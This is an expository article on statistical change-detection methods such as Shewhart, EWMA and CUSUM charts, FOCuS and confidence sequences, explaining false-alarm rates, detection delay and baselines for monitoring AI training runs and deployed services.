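# Statistical early-warning methods for monitoring AI training runs and deployed systems

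## What is monitored, and what counts as a reliable alarm

Statistical early-warning methods read a stream of measurements as it arrives and raise an alarm when the stream stops behaving as it did before. The oldest come from manufacturing. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, who worked at Bell Labs, proposed the control chart, a plot of some quality measurement over time with limits on either side of its usual value. The process was to be checked for a fault only when a point fell outside the limits. AI developers now use the same idea to monitor training runs and deployed systems. Their data often violate the assumptions behind the classical guarantees, which makes it harder to judge how reliable an alarm is.

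### The two settings

Training a large model takes many thousands of small updates, or steps, and the training software logs a few numbers, called telemetry, as it goes. The loss is the model's prediction error on the current batch of data, and it should fall. The gradient norm is the size of the correction that the training algorithm computes from that error. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs, the software also logs the average score, or reward. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, lists loss spikes, gradient norms and parameter norms (the overall size of the model's weights) as its three key signals. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on the further training of DeepSeek models, describes a fuller dashboard with new readings every 500 steps. Part of it covers the health of the run, with loss, gradient norm, counts of invalid numbers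 and the share of the chips' capacity in use. The rest covers what the model can still do, including rewards on small proxy tasks, error on ordinary text and a syntax score on 200 Python problems.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends measuring at least four things for any user-facing service: latency (the time to answer a request), traffic, errors, and saturation (how full the system is). An AI service needs more, because it can answer promptly, return no error code and still be wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, calls such cases silent failures. To catch them, operators need to score outputs for accuracy, relevance or toxicity. For an agent, they also need a record of the tools it called, since it can take an unsafe action and still give a correct final answer.

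### The parts of a monitor

In a monitor on the error rate of a chatbot service, the telemetry is the log of requests, each marked as a success or a failure. The monitored statistic is the number used by the alarm rule, such as the share of requests that failed in the last ten minutes. The baseline describes how this statistic behaves when nothing is wrong, perhaps by its mean and standard deviation over two weeks without incidents. The threshold is how far the statistic can move from the baseline before it triggers the alarm. The response to the alarm might be a message to an engineer or an automatic return to the previous version of the model.

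Each of these choices affects what the monitor can catch. *K2-V2* flags a spike when a score comparing the current loss with its recent history exceeds 5, so its baseline moves with the run. That suits a loss that is supposed to fall, but a lasting change eventually enters the baseline too. As *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out, once the reference window and the current window both hold only readings from after the change, there is no difference left to find, and a detector that keeps no earlier evidence may miss the change permanently.

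Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, think that researchers pay too little attention to the work before monitoring starts: choosing the measurement, checking its quality and studying a stable stretch of data. They also want a written plan for what happens after an alarm. In *SLAI T-Rex*, a person responds to the alarm. If the syntax score declines persistently, a developer could pause training and inspect the recent data.

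### False alarms, delay and lead time

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the change of interest has not happened. The usual measure of how rare false alarms are is the in-control average run length (ARL), the expected number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed, which should be long. The detection delay is the number of readings between a change and the first alarm after it, and it should be short.

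Detecting a change quickly conflicts with avoiding false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated stream whose mean shifts after 500 readings by a tenth of a standard deviation, far too little to see by eye. A rule that accumulates evidence across readings raises its alarm 60 readings after the shift. Halving the threshold would catch the shift much sooner, but on the same data it produces a false alarm at reading 112. Whether a delay of 60 readings is good depends on the sampling rate, since it lasts two months with daily readings and one second at 60 readings per second.

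Lead time is how long before the damage an alarm comes. People often confuse it with detection delay, which is how long the alarm comes after the first measurable sign. Suppose corrupted data enters a training run at step 10,000, the gradient norm immediately starts to behave oddly, and the loss diverges at step 10,900. An alarm at step 10,200 has a detection delay of 200 steps and a lead time of 700. An alarm at step 10,905 still detects the problem, but its lead time is −5 steps, so it comes too late to be a warning. In general, lead time is the gap between the first measurable sign and the damage, minus the detection delay. A better alarm rule can shorten the delay, but it can't give advance warning if the telemetry contains no early sign.

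Google makes the same distinction between alerts that something is broken and alerts that something might break soon. Tests that imitate a user from outside find only problems already under way, but measurements from inside the system can also reveal problems that are about to happen, such as a database that will fill its disk in four hours. Training runs do not always provide such early signs. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the gradient norm gives little warning of a loss spike.

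### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose readings are independent, meaning that earlier readings carry no information about the next one, and normally distributed with known mean and standard deviation. A reading then falls more than three standard deviations from the mean with probability 0.0027. This figure may not hold if either condition fails. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that for an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most about 11% of readings from a stable process fall outside those limits.

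If each check gives a false alarm with probability *p*, independently of the others, the first false alarm comes at check *k* with probability (1 − *p*)^(*k*−1) *p*. The mean of this distribution is 1/*p*, so with *p* = 0.0027 the in-control ARL is about 370 checks. A metric checked every minute gets 1,440 checks a day, so it would give about four false alarms a day on average.

| What the monitor checks | Checks | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
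|---|---|---|---|
| One metric, every 500 steps of a 100,000-step run | 200 | 0.54 | 42% |
| One metric, every step of the same run | 100,000 | 270 | almost 100% |
| One metric, every minute for a day | 1,440 | 3.9 | 98% |
| A thousand metrics, every minute for a day | 1,440,000 | 3,900 | almost 100% |

The expected alarm counts for the thousand metrics add up to the same total whether or not the metrics are correlated. Correlation makes the alarms cluster, so many may arrive on one day and few on the next.

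The table also shows why a false alarm rate of 0.27% means little by itself, since it is only a bound per check. A training run has an end, so the natural bound is on the probability of any false alarm during the run. To keep that probability to at most 5% over 200 checks, it is enough to allow each check a probability of 0.05/200, which moves the limits from 3 to about 3.7 standard deviations. A live service has no last step, so a bound per unit of time fits better. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett, 2026) bounds the probability of at least one false alarm in any moving window, for example any 30 days. The paper uses smartphone data from psychiatric patients, where too many alerts are also a problem for staff.

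A bound on the ARL constrains only the average time to a false alarm, so individual streams can raise one much sooner. With the simple three-standard-deviation check, 24% of streams with nothing wrong produce a false alarm in the first 100 checks. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) notes that, in general, an ARL requirement allows false alarms to cluster at the start. For instance, a rule that raises an alarm at check 1 in half of all runs and at check 739 in the other half has an in-control ARL of exactly 370. A much stricter requirement bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream. A rule with the same nonzero chance of a false alarm at every independent check cannot meet this requirement, because it is certain to raise one eventually.

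Widening the limits reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real shifts. To get one false alarm a month from the thousand metrics, each check must have a false alarm probability of 2.3 in 100 million, which puts the limits at about 5.6 standard deviations. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* gives the expected wait for an alarm after a shift as 1/(1 − β), where β is the chance that a single check misses the shift. If one metric's mean shifts by one standard deviation, the wait is about 44 minutes with limits at 3 standard deviations and more than 300 days with limits at 5.6. Rules that combine evidence from many readings are much better at detecting small shifts, but they involve the same trade-off. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore want the in-control ARL to be based on the consequences of false and missed alarms in the application, though most research uses 200 or 370.

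### What the arithmetic assumes about the readings

Real telemetry is seldom independent and normal with a fixed mean. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough, and it helps to keep them apart.

A stream is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Training loss is the clearest example of a stream that is not stationary. In *Manacá-1B* (2026), a report on a Portuguese-language model, the loss falls from 11.41 to 2.48 over the run, so a mean and standard deviation from the first thousand steps are almost useless for judging what is normal at the end. The gradient norm can also drift. In *K2-V2*, it tends to rise until about halfway through training and then declines.

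Exchangeability means that every reordering of the readings is equally probable. Independent readings from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable readings need not be independent. If each run's readings are independent noise around a level drawn at random once at the start, their order carries no information, yet the early readings help predict the later ones. A daily traffic cycle breaks exchangeability, since shuffling a week of readings would mix quiet nights with busy afternoons. It also breaks stationarity, which can make a fixed threshold raise false alarms. Suppose a service fails on 0.1% of requests at all hours. With 10,000 requests an hour, the hourly error rate stays close to 0.1%. With 10 requests an hour at night, a single failure makes it 10%, an example from Google's *Alerting on SLOs*. This will happen in about one such hour in a hundred, even though the service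 is no worse than at noon.

Autocorrelation is correlation between readings of one stream at different times, and "lag 1" refers to neighbouring readings. Engineers often create it themselves by smoothing. If the chatbot monitor above computes its ten-minute error rate every minute, neighbouring values share nine minutes of data, and one bad minute affects ten checks. Even when the separate minutes are independent and equally busy, the correlation at lag 1 is 0.9. Martin and colleagues say that the standard corrections for repeated testing fit online monitoring badly because of such overlapping windows. Smoothing leaves a stationary stream stationary, so its plot can look well behaved even though the figure of 370 assumes independent readings and the smoothed ones are not. The effect on the false alarm rate has to be calculated separately.

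### Real changes that do no harm

Even when all the assumptions hold and an alarm correctly detects a change, the change may not matter. The gradient norm in *Manacá-1B* stayed near 0.10 for most of training but peaked at 24.5. Such jumps came with brief spikes in the loss but did no lasting damage. *COPUS* (2026), which concerns changing the batch size during training, describes harmless spikes that occur because the learning rate rises with the batch size and one of the optimizer's running averages takes a few steps to adjust. Some developers therefore roll a run back automatically only for wide spikes, since narrow ones recover on their own.

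Heinrichs (2023) observes in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* that, with enough readings, a test will detect any drop in quality, however small, such as a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%. Detecting that drop at three standard errors takes about 43 million graded predictions, while detecting a fall to 94% takes roughly 4,300. He proposes setting a tolerated deviation in advance and raising an alarm only when the evidence shows that quality has moved beyond it. Choosing the tolerance requires a judgement about consequences that no statistical method can supply. Naveed and colleagues place that judgement at the application level, where one can see whether users fail at their tasks.

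Google gives an example from ordinary services. A team promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days and sets an alert for any ten-minute period in which at least 0.1% fail. The alert catches everything that threatens the promise, but it can also fire 144 times a day. Each alert would be factually correct, yet the team could ignore them all and still keep its promise.

### How common failures are

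The value of an alarm also depends on how often failures occur. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors could pick out 100 failing training runs from 200 matched healthy ones before the failure. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, the best usable monitor caught 41% of the failures. The researchers excluded one rule that did better because it read the same quantity that defined many of the failures. If those two rates held for other collections of runs, and the monitor raised every false alarm it was allowed, a thousand runs would give the following results.

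| Share of runs that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3, as in the test | 137 | 133 | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 41 | 180 | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 198 | 2% |

Each row describes the same monitor. If one run in ten fails, a developer who stopped every flagged run would stop more than four healthy runs for each failing one. That would be too many if stopping a run means losing the work, but perhaps acceptable if the developer only spends five minutes checking the logs. If one run in a hundred fails, a monitor that still catches 41% of failures would have to raise a false alarm in only about one healthy run in 240 for even half its alarms to be correct.

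People adjust to these odds even if no one has calculated them. Google reports that engineers who are paged too often skim or ignore pages, sometimes including real ones. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes the same fatigue among teams that continuously check many of a model's input features. It can set in even when every detector stays within its nominal false alarm rate.

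## Change-detection rules and what theory guarantees for independent data

With alarm limits wide enough for a thousand metrics, a monitor that checks each reading separately can take more than 300 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Rules that combine readings detect the same shift in about half an hour. Most of these rules date from the middle of the twentieth century, and the theory behind them is unusually complete for independent readings, a known baseline, and an abrupt, lasting change.

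In the standard setting, readings come from a distribution with density *f*₀ up to an unknown point and from one with density *f*₁ afterwards. The simplest case is a normally distributed metric whose mean rises by δ standard deviations while its spread stays the same. Subtracting the baseline mean from each reading and dividing by the baseline standard deviation gives standardised readings *z*₁, *z*₂, …, with mean 0 before the change and mean δ after it.

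### Shewhart and EWMA charts

The Shewhart chart raises an alarm at reading *n* if

|*z*ₙ| > 3.

A Shewhart chart bases each decision on the current reading alone. According to Xie and colleagues, a Shewhart chart based on the likelihood ratio (explained below) has the highest chance of catching a change on the reading at which it happens, for a given rate of false alarms. But if the chart misses the change on that reading, it is no closer to an alarm on the next one, which explains the average wait of 44 readings after a shift of one standard deviation.

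The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart replaces the single reading with a running average:

*Z*ₙ = λ*z*ₙ + (1 − λ)*Z*ₙ₋₁, starting from *Z*₀ = 0.

The newest reading has weight λ, the one before it λ(1 − λ), and so on. With λ = 1 the chart is a Shewhart chart. Averaging reduces noise. If the readings are independent, the standard deviation of the average *Z*ₙ settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single reading, which is one third for λ = 0.2. The limits can then be much closer to the baseline. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets them at 2.938 standard deviations of *Z*ₙ, so the alarm comes once the average has moved by about 0.98 standard deviations of a single reading.

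### CUSUM as a restarted test

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, builds on the likelihood ratio *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*), the density of a reading after the change divided by its density before. A value above 1 favours a change. For the normal shift, the logarithm of this ratio is

log(*f*₁/*f*₀) = δ(*z* − δ/2).

A reading is evidence of a change only if it lies more than halfway from the old mean to the new one. The densities of independent readings multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total evidence is the sum of the evidence from each reading.

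Abraham Wald used this sum in the 1940s for his sequential probability ratio test. The tester keeps sampling until the sum leaves an interval, then accepts *f*₁ if the sum left at the top and *f*₀ if it left at the bottom. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), if the readings are independent and identically distributed, no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer readings on average, whether *f*₀ or *f*₁ is true.

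A monitor can't stop after accepting *f*₀, because the change may come with the next reading. In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed what amounts to putting the lower limit at zero and starting a new test whenever the old one ends there. Dividing the sum by δ gives the usual form:

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*), starting from *C*₀ = 0.

The allowance *k* is δ/2, and the rule raises an alarm when *C*ₙ exceeds a threshold *h*. A second sum with the signs reversed monitors for downward shifts.

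Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive the same formula another way. Because the time of the change is unknown, they add up the evidence from each possible starting point to the present and take the largest total. Each new reading adds the same amount to all these totals, so the same starting point keeps the largest total unless that total falls below zero, when starting afresh gives a larger one. The method therefore only needs to store the current largest total, however long the stream.

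The Page–Hinkley test is the same rule in a different arrangement. It adds up the terms *z* − *k* without restarts, calls the result *S*ₙ, and raises an alarm when

*S*ₙ − min(*S*₀, …, *S*ₙ) > *h*.

CUSUM restarts from zero whenever *S*ₙ reaches a new minimum. Software for data streams often replaces the baseline mean in this test with the average of all readings so far. The operator then doesn't need to supply a baseline, but the theory for known baselines no longer applies, and an undetected change gradually shifts the average toward the new level.

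### Ten readings by hand

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* simulates a process with a standard deviation of 5 whose mean rises from 50 to 56.6, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. The table shows ten consecutive readings from that simulation, standardised and rounded. The shift begins at reading 6. The allowance is 0.5, the threshold is 5, and both sums start at zero.

| Reading | *z* | *z* − 0.5 | CUSUM *C* | Running sum *S* | Lowest *S* so far | Difference |
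|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.39 | −0.25 | 1.64 |
| 3 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.19 | −0.06 | −0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.59 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.59 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.86 | −0.59 | 1.45 |
| 7 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.84 | 2.25 | −0.59 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.20 | 3.61 | −0.59 | 4.20 |
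| 9 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.84 | 4.25 | −0.59 | 4.84 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.77 | 5.18 | −0.59 | 5.77 |

The alarm comes at reading 10, the fifth reading after the shift. No reading reaches 3, so a Shewhart chart raises no alarm. The largest value before the shift, 2.14 at reading 2, raises the sum, but two ordinary readings then bring it back to zero. The last column is the Page–Hinkley statistic, which matches the CUSUM statistic in every row.

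The sum also estimates when the change began, as the reading after its last zero. Here that is reading 6, which is correct. The average since then is 1.65, somewhat above the true shift of 1.3. An EWMA chart with λ = 0.2 would have raised its alarm earlier, at reading 8, but only by chance, since the two charts are equally fast on average.

The chapter gives these average run lengths for charts that detect shifts in either direction. After a shift, the average run length is the average number of readings up to and including the alarm.

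| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, limits at 3 | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (in-control ARL) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

CUSUM detects a one-standard-deviation shift four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and has fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more, so some operators run both.

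### Why rarer false alarms cost so little delay

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, gives an approximation by David Siegmund for the ARL of a one-sided CUSUM:

ARL ≈ (e^(2*kb*) − 2*kb* − 1) / (2*k*²), where *b* = *h* + 1.166.

With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the formula gives an ARL of 938 for a single sum. A chart with two sums has twice the false alarm rate, which halves the ARL to 469, close to the exact 465. Replacing *k* with *k* − δ in the same formula gives the delay after a shift of δ. For a shift of one standard deviation, the delay is 10.3 readings, compared with the exact 10.4.

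The formula also explains the trade-off between false alarms and delay. Before a change, each reading lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so the sum reaches the threshold *h* only after an unusual run of high readings. The ARL therefore grows exponentially with *h*. After a shift of one standard deviation, each reading raises the sum by 0.5 on average, so the delay grows only in proportion to *h*.

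A general version of this argument uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, the average of log(*f*₁/*f*₀) when the readings come from *f*₁. *D* is the average evidence for the change from each reading taken after it. If the mean of normally distributed readings shifts by δ standard deviations, *D* is δ²/2, or 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

Now let *a* be the threshold for the undivided sum of log-likelihood ratios. If nothing has changed, a single test that starts at zero reaches *a* with probability at most e^(−*a*), a bound that goes back to Wald. On average it takes at least e^*a* restarts before one of them produces a false alarm, so the ARL is at least e^*a*. An operator who wants a given ARL can therefore set *a* to log(ARL). After the change the sum climbs by *D* per reading, which gives

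delay ≈ log(ARL) / *D*.

Wang and Xie state this as a lower limit for every rule as the ARL grows, and CUSUM attains it. For an ARL of 10,000 and a shift of one standard deviation, the delay is 9.21/0.5, or about 18 readings. This first-order law ignores terms that stop growing as the ARL increases. Siegmund's formula puts the delay of a one-sided CUSUM at 15 readings. The law is more accurate about how much delay a stricter requirement adds, which is 4.6 readings for a tenfold increase in the ARL.

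For the thousand metrics checked every minute, one false alarm a month requires an ARL of 43.2 million checks per metric. The law gives a delay of 35 minutes for a one-standard-deviation shift, and Siegmund's formula gives 33. Halving the shift quadruples the delay. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,800 readings to detect with an ARL of 10,000. The simulation by Xie and colleagues had a delay of only 60 readings because its threshold was low and its stream happened to trigger the alarm early. For that rule, Siegmund's formula gives an average delay of about 250 readings when the sum starts at zero, and an in-control ARL of only about 1,000.

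### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

No rule can have the shortest delay for every possible change point, so optimality results need a single measure of delay. In 1971 Gary Lorden used the average delay when both the change point and the readings before it are the least favourable. He proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this measure, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the shortest possible delay approaches 1 as the required ARL grows.

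George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any required ARL, not only in the limit of large ARLs. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) restates the theorem for independent and identically distributed observations. The theorem covers only the change that the operator designed the rule for. For example, a CUSUM with allowance 0.5 is optimal for a shift of one standard deviation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is optimal for a shift of 0.3 standard deviations.

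The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios from all possible starting points, where CUSUM takes the largest:

*R*ₙ = (1 + *R*ₙ₋₁) × *f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ), starting from *R*₀ = 0.

Its false alarm guarantee has a short proof. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio of a new reading averages 1, so *R* grows by exactly 1 per reading on average. At the alarm, the expected value of *R* therefore equals the expected number of readings. Since *R* has then reached the threshold *A*, the ARL is at least *A*. (E-detectors extend this idea to cases without fully specified densities.)

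On the ten readings above, with an assumed shift of one standard deviation, *R* is 286 at reading 8, 544 at reading 9 and 1,381 at reading 10. With a threshold of 931, the exact ARL of the upward CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts raises its alarm at reading 10, as CUSUM does. Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic measure of delay than Lorden's. It averages over the earlier readings instead of taking the worst case. According to Xie and colleagues, the delay of Shiryaev–Roberts by that measure stays within a constant of the best possible. In practice, the choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts matters far less than the assumptions they share.

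### When the size of the shift is unknown

CUSUM requires an assumed shift size. If the real shift is less than half that size, the sum still drifts downwards after the change. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, note that the rule then has almost no power. Averaging over a fixed window can also miss small shifts. In their example, a window of 50 readings quickly detects a shift of one standard deviation but misses a shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

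The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test tries every shift size as well as every starting point. For a given start, the best-fitting shift is the average of the readings since then. With a known baseline the statistic is

*G*ₙ = max over *j* < *n* of (*z*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *z*ₙ)² / (2(*n* − *j*)).

This has no simple recursion, because the best-fitting shift changes with each reading, and a possible start time that doesn't fit best now may do so later. A direct calculation compares *n* possible start times at reading *n*, or about 500 billion comparisons over a million readings.

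Romano and colleagues avoid most of this work without any approximation. Their algorithm, Functional Online CuSUM (FOCuS), runs Page's recursion for all shift sizes μ at once:

*Q*ₙ(μ) = max(0, *Q*ₙ₋₁(μ) + μ(*z*ₙ − μ/2)).

For each starting point, the evidence as a function of μ is a parabola. Two starting points differ only in the readings between them, so at any given μ, every later reading adds the same amount to both parabolas. If one starting point has more evidence than another at some value of μ, it always will. Once a starting point no longer has the most evidence at any value of μ, the algorithm can discard it permanently.

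After the ten readings above, four of the ten possible starts for an upward shift remain candidates: readings 1, 2, 5 and 6. The start at reading 6 gives the highest value for every assumed shift between 1.0 and 3.3 standard deviations, and it gives the overall maximum, 6.84. For each remaining start, the algorithm stores its time, the sum of readings up to that time, and the smallest shift for which that start gives the highest value.

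The surviving starts are corners of the convex hull of the cumulative sum, the outline that a taut string would make around its graph. A random walk has few such corners. Romano and colleagues show that if no change has occurred, the expected number of survivors in each direction is at most log *n* + 1, which is under 15 for a million readings. Updating the list takes constant time on average, since each start enters once and leaves at most once. The time needed to find the highest parabola grows with log *n*. Their program processes a million readings in less than a second on an ordinary computer. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) extends the approach to other families of distributions and removes the logarithmic growth. *focus and focus-cpt* (2026) describes software for R and Python.

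Searching over all shifts requires a higher threshold for the same ARL. Romano and colleagues compared FOCuS with ten parallel CUSUMs, each with its own assumed shift, at an ARL of one million. The parallel CUSUMs were slightly faster when the real shift matched one of the ten assumed values. FOCuS could be much faster when the shift fell between those values, and especially when it fell outside their range. With twenty CUSUMs the differences were small, so an operator who can name a plausible range of shifts loses little detection speed by using a grid of CUSUMs.

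### Where the assumptions enter

| Result | Independence | Known baseline | Abrupt, lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart: ARL = 1/*p* | Chances of no alarm multiply | Determines *p* | Not used |
| EWMA: limits from √(λ/(2 − λ)) | Variances add without covariances | Determines centre and scale | Not used |
| CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts: lower bounds on the ARL | Each likelihood ratio averages 1, whatever came before | *f*₀ must be the true distribution | Not used |
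| Siegmund's formula | Normal readings add up independently | Determines centre and scale | Used for the delay only |
| Delay ≈ log(ARL)/*D* | Evidence accumulates at a steady rate | Determines *D* and the threshold | *f*₁ must hold until the alarm |
| Lorden's and Moustakides's optimality | Used before and after the change | Used | Used, with *f*₁ known |
| FOCuS: exact value of the GLR statistic | Not used | Optional | Not used |
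| FOCuS: cost growing with log *n* | Used for the noise | Not used | Bound covers at most one change |

The delay results depend on what the change looks like, although the false alarm guarantees do not. If a metric's mean drifts upwards by a thousandth of a standard deviation per reading, the average step of a CUSUM with allowance 0.5 is negative for the first 500 readings. A one-standard-deviation shift that lasts only five readings adds 2.5 to the sum on average, which is half the alarm threshold.

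FOCuS computes its statistic exactly for any data, because the calculation is purely algebraic. Its alarms may still be unreliable, since a threshold chosen for independent readings can be wrong for correlated ones. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for autoregressive data.

An alarm can also come from a change that the rule was not designed to detect. Bourazas considers an upward CUSUM with an in-control ARL of 200. If the standard deviation doubles while the mean stays the same, the ARL falls to about 15. An engineer who assumed that such an alarm meant a rise in the mean would look for the wrong fault.

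### Baselines estimated from few readings

In practice nobody knows the baseline exactly. If the operator estimates the mean by averaging *m* independent readings, the standard error is 1/√*m* standard deviations, and about a third of baselines are off by at least that much. The error enters every later reading in the same direction, so CUSUM accumulates it as if it were a small real shift. The table applies Siegmund's formula to a two-sided CUSUM with allowance 0.5, assuming that the baseline mean is off by exactly one standard error and that the standard deviation is known.

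| Baseline readings | Error in the mean | ARL with *h* = 5 | ARL with *h* = 16.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact baseline | 0 | 469 | 43.2 million |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 454 | 28 million |
| 100 | 0.1 | 351 | 4.0 million |
| 25 | 0.2 | 192 | 0.21 million |

The last column gives the threshold for one false alarm a month across a thousand metrics. At that threshold, a metric whose baseline estimate comes from 100 readings and is off by one standard error produces about eleven times as many false alarms as planned. Meeting a stricter false-alarm limit takes more baseline data.

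Errors in the estimated standard deviation also change the ARL. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* finds that with the standard recommendation of 25 groups of four or five readings, one estimate in ten falls below 90% of the true value. By Siegmund's formula, an estimate 10% too low cuts the ARL from 469 to 195. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a textbook example in which using an estimated variance makes the true ARL differ from the intended one by two orders of magnitude.

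Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated a CUSUM with an intended ARL of 100 and found that estimation error still had a substantial effect with 1,000 baseline readings. Adjusting the threshold until the ARL averages 100 across possible baselines makes the problem slightly worse, because a few baselines with very long run lengths dominate the average. The adjustment therefore lowers the threshold, and more baselines end up with short run lengths. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even where the ARL increases. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) recommends at least 100 baseline samples, each of five readings in its examples, to limit very early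 false alarms on an EWMA chart that monitors variance.

Gandy and Kvaløy propose resampling the baseline data many times, measuring how much the required threshold varies, and choosing one high enough that about 90% of baselines reach the intended ARL. In an example with 100 baseline readings, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* finds that this adjustment widens the EWMA limits from 2.938 to 3.384 standard deviations of the average. Gandy and Kvaløy describe the extra detection delay as modest.

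Another remedy is to keep updating the baseline. A self-starting CUSUM compares each reading with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones, then transforms the result to be exactly standard normal if nothing has changed. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, point out that this restores the intended ARL exactly only if the data are normal and the operator collects fresh warm-up readings after every alarm.

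Other statisticians had objected that the ARL still varies with the first few readings. Lombard and Hawkins reply that this variation averages out because each warm-up sample is used for only one run length. Their argument applies to a developer who monitors many training runs, each with its own warm-up, but not to the operator of a live service who keeps one baseline through many alarms, because an unrepresentative baseline would affect all of them.

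FOCuS also has a version that estimates the mean before the change from the stream itself. In simulations by Romano and colleagues with 100,000 readings before the change, this version clearly outperformed the known-baseline version when the latter's mean was estimated from a small training sample. When the training sample was about as large as the set of readings before the change, the known-baseline version was better at detecting very small shifts.

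## Interval and betting methods that can be checked at every step

CUSUM reaches its intended ARL only if the operator knows the baseline distribution, and any finite ARL means that a false alarm will come eventually. A newer family of methods needs weaker assumptions, and most of them bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs and however often someone checks it. Statisticians call such a bound anytime-valid. The main ideas are more than fifty years old, but few statisticians worked on them until about 2017, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022).

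### Three kinds of interval

Suppose an operator has 100 independent, normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1. A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 0.196 to either side of their average. A 95% prediction interval for the next reading extends 1.97 to either side, because it also includes the noise in that reading. A monitor that flagged every new reading outside the confidence interval would flag about 85% of them even when nothing was wrong.

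A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each reading, that all contain the mean with a probability of at least 95%. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference from ordinary confidence intervals in the position of the words "for every *t*":

- confidence interval: for every *t*, P(interval *t* contains the mean) ≥ 95%
- confidence sequence: P(for every *t*, interval *t* contains the mean) ≥ 95%

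Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula for readings whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. After *t* readings, the interval is

average ± 1.7 √((log log(2*t*) + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) / *t*),

where α is the allowed probability of error. The table gives the distance from the centre to either end for α = 0.05.

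| Readings so far | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.97 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 1.96 | 0.042 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 1.96 | 0.0043 |

The confidence sequence is about twice as wide as the confidence interval, so it needs four to five times as much data to reach the same precision. Howard and colleagues also construct a tighter version that stays within a factor of two of the interval's width across sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude.

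### Why a recomputed 95% interval eventually excludes the truth

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its stated coverage only at a single time chosen in advance. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that checking accumulating trial data ten times without adjustment raises a nominal 5% error rate to nearly 20%.

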